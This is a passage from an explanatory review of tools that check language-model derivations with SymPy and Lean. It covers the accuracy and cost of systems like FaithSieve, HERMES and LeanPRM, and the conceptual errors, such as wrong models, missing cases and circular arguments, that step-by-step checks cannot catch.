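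The improvement with GPT-5.4 came partly from fewer false alarms. In a single reading, the model rejected 33 of the 153 correct proofs, while FaithSieve rejected 14. Each accepted 8 of the 197 wrong proofs. On 200 university-level proofs, FaithSieve found the right step in 84.5%, compared with 75.0% for a single reading. It got all 40 linear algebra proofs right, but 60% of the 30 in convex analysis.

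The faithfulness test is weaker than these results suggest. Human experts reviewed 135 Lean statements from earlier runs and found 20 unfaithful, 13 of which the test had accepted. About 11% of the accepted statements were unfaithful, compared with 15% of all the statements. Such a weak filter seems unlikely to explain the ten-point drop when Wang and colleagues relaxed it, though the statements in the review may have differed from those in the trial.

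One of the paper's examples also shows that refuting a value does not establish the correct one. A proof had derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. Lean proved that a is not 4/3. The paper states that the correct value is 4/5, but doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. Lean had not checked the value 4/5. Any correction offered alongside a refutation needs its own check.

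### Checking while the model works

Safe and FaithSieve check finished work. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lets a model call Lean in the middle of a solution, so it can catch a mistake before later steps depend on it. One helper model translates the step into Lean, and the main model compares the Lean statement, translated back into English, with the original step. Another helper then tries to prove both the statement and its negation. The main model receives a verdict of correct, incorrect or unverified, then continues, revises the step or tries another approach.

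HERMES also stores each proved step. When it checks a new step, it retrieves the three most relevant stored ones and supplies them as premises. This connects the verdicts over a long solution, but if Lean proves a mistranslated step, that step can become a premise for later ones.

| Model | AIME 2025, without Lean | AIME 2025, HERMES | HARDMath2, without Lean | HARDMath2, HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
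| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 30.0% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| o3-mini | 63.3% | 86.7% | 23.2% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 70.0% | 25.6% | 33.6% |

The AIME set has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek-V3.2's 20-point gain means it solved six more problems. An updated version of Safe used the same helper models as HERMES and chose among five DeepSeek-V3.2 solutions. It solved 60% of the AIME problems and 30.3% of those in HARDMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems. Lean seems to help more when a model can act on the verdict, though HERMES solved only three more AIME problems than Safe.

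DeepSeek-V3.2 called the checker 5.5 times per problem on the MATH dataset and 10.4 times on AIME. The prover found proofs for 87% of the translated steps on MATH and 76% on AIME. Human reviewers judged 86% of the MATH translations and 80% of the AIME translations faithful, so some of the verdicts that guided the model were about claims different from the ones it had made.

### What the checks cost

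A SymPy check takes a few hundredths of a second of processor time. Lean also runs on an ordinary processor, and most of the computation is done by the language models that write the statements and search for proofs. Safe needed an average of 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts per step, or about eight model queries. A 50-step derivation would take about 400 queries.

Liu and colleagues report that halving the limit from 16 proof attempts to 8 cut the average number of attempts by 4.3, to 2.67, while the prover still proved more than 80% of the statements. These figures are inconsistent if the prover makes its attempts one at a time. Fewer than 20% of the statements would need more than eight attempts, so the lower limit could save at most 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 attempts on average. The lower limit still makes sense, because attempts 9 to 16 add few proofs.

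FaithSieve requires much more computation. In a test on 50 problems with GPT-5.4, it used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as a single reading. Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary model judgments would work as well with a similar number of tokens. On 200 reasoning tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, FaithSieve found the right step 61% of the time, while a vote among 241 separate readings, using about the same number of tokens, scored 51%. A more elaborate system without Lean split up the proofs and had models argue over possible errors. It reached 55.5% with 83% of the tokens.

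HERMES can use less computation than methods that check several complete solutions because it writes only one. Its main model used four to six times fewer reasoning tokens than methods that choose among five solutions. The helper models have 8 billion parameters each, so they add little computation when the main model is much larger. With the small Qwen3-8B as the main model, the updated Safe outperformed HERMES once it chose among 20 or more solutions, but at that point it used about 28 times as many tokens.

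Another way to save money is to use Lean only to create training data. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) had Claude models write proofs in which each English sentence came with its own Lean step. The models got no feedback from Lean, so their real mistakes stayed in the proofs. Steps before the first Lean failure were labeled correct, and the failing step and all later ones incorrect. Another model call removed proofs that failed only because of the Lean code. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps, without human labeling.

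The trained checker reads only English and mathematical notation, so using it requires no translation or proof search. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model once on these labels and once on PRM800K, a large set of human labels:

| Benchmark | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
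| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data, so the other four benchmarks are better evidence. The Lean labels gave better results on three of them and worse results on ProcessBench. When the checker chose among 16 proofs of olympiad problems, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, only slightly above the 32.4% expected from random choice.

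The labels also contain many false alarms. In the two largest classes of mathematical error, a judge model found no error in 26 of 60 steps labelled wrong. These were mostly correct steps whose Lean code had failed for other reasons.

The checker's score also cannot replace an algebra check. In one example, a version of the checker trained for longer accepted a proof containing a false algebraic identity that Lean's `ring` tactic had rejected.

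### Proof search, library coverage and translation

When Lean reaches no verdict on a step, more computing time only sometimes helps. The cause may be the translation, the proof search or a gap in Mathlib.

Ospanov and colleagues separated the effects of translation and proof search by varying the number of attempts at each on HARDMath2, using DeepSeek-V3.1. With up to four proof attempts, raising the limit on translation attempts from one to four increased accuracy from 16.6% to 30.3%. With up to four translation attempts, raising the limit on proof attempts from one to four increased accuracy from 23.7% to 30.3%, and raising it to 16 increased accuracy only to 31.8%. Translation was the larger obstacle at first, but once HERMES could retry it, most of the remaining failures came from proof search. More retries also let more unfaithful translations through.

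Extra attempts help less when Mathlib lacks the definitions or theorems that a step needs. Ospanov and colleagues report that Mathlib has more than 56,000 declarations in algebra but only about 5,800 in geometry. In their samples of 100 proved and 100 unproved steps, equations and polynomials made up 37 of the proved steps and 13 of the unproved ones, while geometry made up 7 and 30.

The number of Mathlib declarations in a field is only a rough guide to how often a prover succeeds there. In FormalStep, the prover succeeded on 81.4% of combinatorics statements and 81.7% of algebra statements, although Mathlib has far fewer declarations in combinatorics. The rate for geometry was lower, at 72.3%, but geometry made up only 873 of the 30,809 statements. Steps that are hard to express in Lean may never have reached the prover.

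Length alone does not prevent a derivation from being checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimization problems. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean certificate, although people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs in the same release yet. Lean can therefore check arguments that people can't yet follow.

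Matching the formal statement to the written one is still a problem at this level. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, examines the 722 papers in OpenAI's release. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper's main Lean theorem was a corollary rather than the 1960 conjecture in the headline. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

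### Which step gets which check

A sensible rule is to use the cheapest check that can settle the step and pass it on only if the result is undecided:

| Kind of step | Check | If it remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, or an identity between polynomials or rational functions | Exact calculation in SymPy, with denominators recorded | Look for a parsing error, since the test should settle it |
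| Identity with roots, logarithms or trigonometric functions | Random points, then simplification | Lean, with the side conditions as premises |
| Integral, sum or root | The reverse operation in SymPy | Numerical estimate, then a person |
| One equation following from another, an inequality or a split into cases | Lean, trying both the statement and its negation | Smaller steps, then a person |
| Definition | No proof needed, but check that the symbol is new | A person |
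| Geometry from a diagram, or a choice of model | A person | Report the assumption with the result |

Suppose SymPy settles 40 steps of a 50-step derivation. At Safe's average of eight queries per step, checking the other ten in Lean would take about 80 queries, compared with 400 for all 50. If the budget doesn't cover all ten, the checker can start with the ones that support the most later steps. A process reward model can help order the rest, but any step the checker doesn't reach remains undecided.

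Flagged steps should be checked again before anyone changes the derivation. For the careless writer in the earlier example, a person would read 59 flagged steps instead of all 1,000. A second automatic check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would confirm about 32 of the 40 real errors and fewer than one of the 19 false alarms. It would also wrongly clear about eight real errors, so a step on which the two checks disagree should stay undecided until someone reads it.

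## Errors that remain when every step passes

A step check tests whether each line follows from the lines it relies on, not whether the opening lines describe the problem correctly or the last line answers the question. For example, Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that valid calculations from a mistaken premise can pass their checker. Formalizing more of the argument in Lean can expose some of these errors, but not all.

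### The wrong model

Suppose someone drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. A writer calculates the average speed as (30 + 60)/2 = 45 km/h. SymPy confirms the arithmetic, but the answer is wrong because average speed is total distance divided by total time. If the town is 60 km away, the trip out takes two hours and the trip back takes one, so the driver covers 120 km in three hours and averages 40 km/h. The average would be 45 km/h if the driver had spent equal times at the two speeds.

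Once someone has written the correct definition, Lean can prove the answer for any distance d:

```lean
example (d : ℝ) (hd : 0 < d) : 2 * d / (d / 30 + d / 60) = 40 := by
  rw [div_eq_iff (by positivity)]
  ring
```

But if the translator defines average speed as the mean of the two speeds, Lean can prove that the answer is 45. A formal statement includes its writer's model of the problem, so proving the statement is no evidence that the model is right.

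### Theorems used outside their conditions

Let S = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …. Everything after the first term is twice the whole series, so S = 1 + 2S, which gives S = −1. A sum of positive numbers can't be negative, yet the algebra is correct. The mistake was to treat S as a finite number, when the first n terms add up to 2ⁿ − 1, which grows without limit. The same method works for T = 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, where T = 1 + T/2 gives the correct value, 2, because this series converges, meaning that its running total approaches a fixed number.

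Whether Lean catches the error in the argument that S = 1 + 2 + 4 + ⋯ equals −1 depends on how the translator writes S. If S is any real number that satisfies S = 1 + 2S, Lean proves S = −1. If S is Mathlib's infinite sum, the equation S = 1 + 2S itself needs a proof. The Mathlib theorem that separates the first term from the rest requires a proof that the series converges, but this series diverges. Mathlib gives a divergent sum the value 0, and substituting 0 for S turns the equation into 0 = 1, which Lean can refute.

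Exchanging a limit and an integral can fail in a similar way. Take the functions fₙ(x) = nx(1 − x²)ⁿ for x between 0 and 1. At every fixed x, fₙ(x) tends to 0 as n grows. A writer might conclude that the integral also tends to 0, but it equals n/(2n + 2), which tends to ½:

| n | Value at x = ½ | Highest value | Integral from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.34 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.28 | 0.495 |
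| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹²³ | 13.56 | 0.4995 |

The graph has a hump that moves toward x = 0, becoming taller and narrower while the area under it stays close to ½. The functions do tend to 0, and the integral of 0 is 0, but the writer wrongly assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit.

Mathlib's dominated convergence theorem allows this exchange if one function with a finite integral is at least as large as |fₙ| for every n. Here, any such function would have to be at least about 0.37/x near 0, and the area under that curve is infinite, so nobody can give Lean the proof that the theorem requires. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) uses an unjustified exchange of this kind as an example of a "hidden assumption", one of ten types of error in its classification of models' proofs.

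A language model made a related mistake on a problem about three polynomials, Q, R and S, in PHYRD, a benchmark of theoretical-physics derivations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, report that DeepSeek V4 Pro started from a condition meaning that each pair of polynomials has a common root. It concluded that all three share one. They give this counterexample:

- Q = (1 − t)(1 − 2t)(1 − 3t)
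- R = (1 − t)(1 − 4t)
- S = (1 − 2t)(1 − 4t)

Q and R share the root 1, Q and S share ½, and R and S share ¼, but no number is a root of all three. A computer algebra system would confirm the three pairwise conditions and report no error. If someone stated as a Lean theorem that pairwise shared roots imply a root common to all three, this counterexample would refute it.

### Missing cases, circular arguments and dead ends

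Suppose a writer tries to prove that n² + n is always even by noting that if n is even, then n² and n are both even, so their sum is even. This step is correct, so a check of it returns "holds", but the proof omits odd n. If the translator states the theorem for every whole number n, Lean rejects the proof because the odd case is unproved.

LeanSide, Guo and colleagues' system for checking students' linear algebra proofs, verifies the separate steps and then tries to assemble them into a proof of the whole problem. Experts found that 57 of the 137 submitted proofs contained a wrong step and another 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. A perfect step checker would therefore have passed about 30% of the flawed proofs.

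Circular arguments can also consist entirely of true statements. Calculus students often use L'Hôpital's rule to show that sin x/x tends to 1 as x tends to 0, differentiating the top and bottom. But the usual textbook proof that the derivative of sin x is cos x depends on this limit. A Lean proof can't use a result that depends on the theorem it is proving, but Mathlib proves the derivative of sine in another way, so Lean would accept the L'Hôpital argument. The Lean proof is valid, but the student's argument is still circular if their textbook uses the limit to find the derivative.

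Other derivations make no progress. Given x + y = 10 and xy = 21, a writer looking for x might find that x² + y² = 100 − 42 = 58, and then that (x + y)² = 58 + 42 = 100. Both calculations are correct, but the second only returns to the starting point. In the LeanSide study, one student learned from comments in the Lean code that a verified step was true only because both sides reduced to 0 = 0. Lean confirms such steps, but the theorem remains unproved.

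A solver that misreads a question can correctly answer a different one. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* describes a problem that fixed the normalization of a charge, meaning the constant factor in its definition. The model Kimi K3 derived the requested expression, then multiplied it by e to get the more familiar textbook version. The multiplication was correct, but the result was no longer the requested quantity. To catch this error mechanically, someone has to translate the question into Lean without looking at the solution. Lean can then test whether the final formula equals the requested quantity.

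These errors differ in how much further formalization would help:

| Error | Does formalizing more help? | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem used outside its conditions | Yes, once the objects have formal definitions | That the definitions match the objects in the problem |
| Missing case | Yes, if the translator states the whole theorem | That the theorem covers every permitted value |
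| Circular argument | Usually, since a Lean proof can use only established results | That the conclusion isn't among the premises |
| Steps that lead nowhere | Yes, because the goal remains unproved | Whether another strategy would work |
| Misread problem | Only if someone translates the question separately | That the translation matches the question |
| Wrong model | Rarely | That the definitions and laws fit the situation |

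### Units and limiting cases

Some modelling errors are easy to find without a formal proof. A units check, which tests whether both sides of an equation have the same units, would have caught an error Qwen3.7-Max made on a string-theory problem in PHYRD. The problem used two time variables, one a pure number and the other a physical coordinate, with a conversion factor between them. The model correctly found the string's frequencies in the first variable, then treated them as energies without applying the factor. This equated pure numbers with energies, which have units.

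Checking units doesn't reveal the error in the average speed, because the correct answer, 40, and the wrong one, 45, are both in km/h. Testing an extreme case does reveal it. Suppose the driver travels 30 km out at 30 km/h and returns at only 1 km/h. The trip out takes one hour and the trip back takes 30, so the average is 60/31, or about 1.9 km/h. The writer's method of averaging the two speeds gives 15.5 km/h, which is clearly wrong for a driver who spent nearly all the time at 1 km/h.

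A wrong model can pass checks of both units and limiting cases. Consider a solid ball rolling down a slope at angle θ. Treating it as a block sliding without friction gives an acceleration of g sin θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall. The units are right, and the formula gives 0 on level ground and g for a vertical drop. But a ball that rolls without slipping has to gain rotation as well as speed, so its acceleration is only (5/7)g sin θ. On a 30° slope, that is 3.5 m/s² instead of 4.9 m/s². The vertical case doesn't reveal the error because a ball dropped beside a vertical wall doesn't roll, so it does accelerate at g.

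### How common these errors are

Error analyses of language models usually separate calculation errors from conceptual ones. *PhysMaster* (2025), which describes an AI system for physics research, defines conceptual errors as "using the wrong physics", including wrong laws, assumptions or readings of the problem. It uses a separate category for errors where the physics is right but the derivation or calculation is wrong.

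Zhang and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence because they compared answers with and without tools. Five models worked on 43 problems that changed a condition in a published paper and asked what followed. In the tool-assisted runs, four of the models could use Python with SymPy and search for papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered through its chat interface. These are the numbers of incorrect parts in the 209 pairs of answers that could be compared:

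| Main error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Conceptual | 70 | 75 |
| Inference not proved | 28 | 16 |
| Missing or unsupported part | 74 | 50 |

Calculation errors fell by almost half, while conceptual errors rose slightly, mostly because of GLM-5.2. For the other four models together, conceptual errors fell from 60 to 52 and calculation errors from 93 to 43. The models had different reasoning budgets in the two settings, so the tools may not have caused all of the change. Still, the results are consistent with algebra checks removing many slips but leaving most conceptual errors in place.

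Conceptual errors also become a smaller share of failures as models improve, at least on carefully specified problems. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* divides 39 models into a stronger and a weaker half:

| Main cause of a wrong answer | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual error | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Calculation error | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Familiar result used in place of the one requested | 23.4% | 13.4% |
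| Instructions not followed | 31.5% | 20.8% |

The percentages are shares of failures, which were rare among the best models. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all 75 questions correctly. The last category includes correct answers that the model failed to put in a box, so it overstates how often models answered the wrong question. The researchers rewrote ambiguous problems to specify missing assumptions and conventions. People with ordinary problems have to settle these themselves before starting, so the benchmark probably understates errors of interpretation.

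The mix of calculation and conceptual errors also depends on the task. In *EngTrace* (2025), three experts read 137 wrong answers to engineering problems from four models. Calculation errors were the most common type for every model, and conceptual errors were less common on easy problems than on harder ones. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) studied much smaller models on physics questions and found that misapplied concepts were the most common error under every training method. For Llama 3.2 1B, 89.7% of wrong answers contained a misapplied concept, 55% a calculation error and 22.3% a misreading of the problem, with some answers counted in more than one group.

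In mathematical proofs, the counterpart of a wrong model is often an unsupported premise. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) audits eight failed proofs and attributes every failure to "premise smuggling", where the proof depends on a claim the language model never justified. Eight proofs are too few to estimate how common this is, but the finding is another reason to trace each premise to its source.

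### Would a formal library of physics help?

A library could define average speed, force or energy once and require every derivation to use those definitions. A writer who claimed that the driver averaged 45 km/h would then have to prove that total distance divided by total time is 45, and the proof would fail. A theorem about sliding blocks could also require a proof that the object doesn't rotate. Such a library would turn some modelling errors into misapplied theorems, which Lean can catch. This could be valuable because *PhysElite* (2026), an olympiad physics benchmark, lists applying laws outside their valid conditions as one of its six main types of error.

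Someone would still have to decide which definition or law fits the situation. If a problem describes a ball that "goes down a smooth slope", a library can state the laws for sliding and for rolling, but it can't establish which one the problem's author meant. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* argues more broadly that physics problems are less formally specified than mathematical ones, and that the validity of a theory ultimately depends on experimental evidence.

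Gao and colleagues rate approximations, along with limits, as only partly verifiable by their SymPy agent. Physicists often replace sin θ with θ for small angles, although the two are equal only at θ = 0. A zero test would reject the replacement even if it was reasonable. Lean can prove that the error is at most |θ|³/6. The relative error is about 0.17% at θ = 0.1 radians and about 19% at 1 radian. Whether either is small enough depends on what the result is for.

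AMBER, a Lean benchmark introduced in *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), deals with part of this problem for applied mathematics. It covers optimization, numerical algebra, convex analysis and probability. Yang and colleagues found that when a Lean theorem says only that a solution exists, models sometimes prove it without finding the solution. For example, a general theorem about continuous functions shows that x² − 6x has a minimum between 0 and 10, but not that the minimum is at x = 3. AMBER therefore requires the model to define the answer, then prove that it is correct. General-purpose models did better on AMBER than specialized theorem provers, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the provers being worse at following instructions.

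AMBER also includes tasks it calls modelling. The model receives an optimization problem in Lean, rewrites it in a form that is easier to solve and proves that the two versions are equivalent. This checks a real part of an applied mathematician's work, but the original problem is already formal. If a problem about delivery routes omits the rule that trucks must return to the depot, an equivalent version will omit it too. Equivalence also doesn't guarantee that the new version is easier to solve. Every problem is equivalent to itself, so the general template would accept the original unchanged, and a task must also specify what form the new version should take.

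Libraries are likely to help most when the words in a problem have standard meanings and the laws have clear conditions, and less when the main difficulty is deciding what an informal description leaves out. Most studies count both kinds of error as conceptual, so the share of each is uncertain.

### What a reviewer should read first

Once SymPy or Lean has checked the algebra, a person can leave the routine calculations until last and begin with the parts that the tools took for granted:

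1. **The question and the final line.** Is this the requested quantity, for all the permitted values and in the right units?
2. **The opening equations and definitions.** Does each one come from the problem, a known law or an assumption that the writer has stated?
3. **Named theorems, limits and approximations.** Has the writer shown that their conditions hold?
4. **Divisions into cases.** Do the cases cover every possibility, including endpoints and zero?

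For the average-speed problem, a reviewer who started this way would question the formula before checking the arithmetic. It also makes sense to keep reading to the end after finding a mistake. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate entire proofs because the first error was often a minor slip, while a later one invalidated the argument.

A derivation needs this reading even when its final answer matches a known one. In the quantum field theory benchmark, on average 7.2% of correct answers came with a derivation that didn't support them. This figure is approximate because a language model judged the derivations, and its judgments matched those of human experts only 73% of the time.

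Language models can suggest where to look for errors, but they can't yet reliably replace the reviewer. Kong and colleagues tested 11 model configurations on 888 proofs. The best configuration rejected invalid proofs for the right reason only 55.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones, even counting rejections made for the wrong reason. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer would still need to know how often they miss errors.

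### Whether a "verified" mark makes people less careful

In the LeanSide study, green marks led some students to miss mistranslated steps, but a mark on the whole proof didn't immediately reassure students who had doubts. One student had rated their confidence 2 out of 5 and was surprised when the system accepted the proof. They became more confident only after confirming that each translated step matched what they had meant and reading a warning that explained a gap.

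Twenty of the 23 students said it was useful to know that Lean code existed behind the feedback, although reading it gave them no further information they needed. One of them learned little from the code but said its existence increased their trust. That trust is reasonable for the algebra, but the code's existence does not show whether the model or the translation is right.

The study had no comparison group without the marks, so it can't show how much the marks affected students' care. The researchers also asked students after each round whether the translations matched their meaning, which probably made them more careful. Experienced reviewers may behave differently from students. Until someone tests this directly, a label that specifies what the tool checked, such as "algebra checked, choice of formula not checked", is safer than a general "verified" label.
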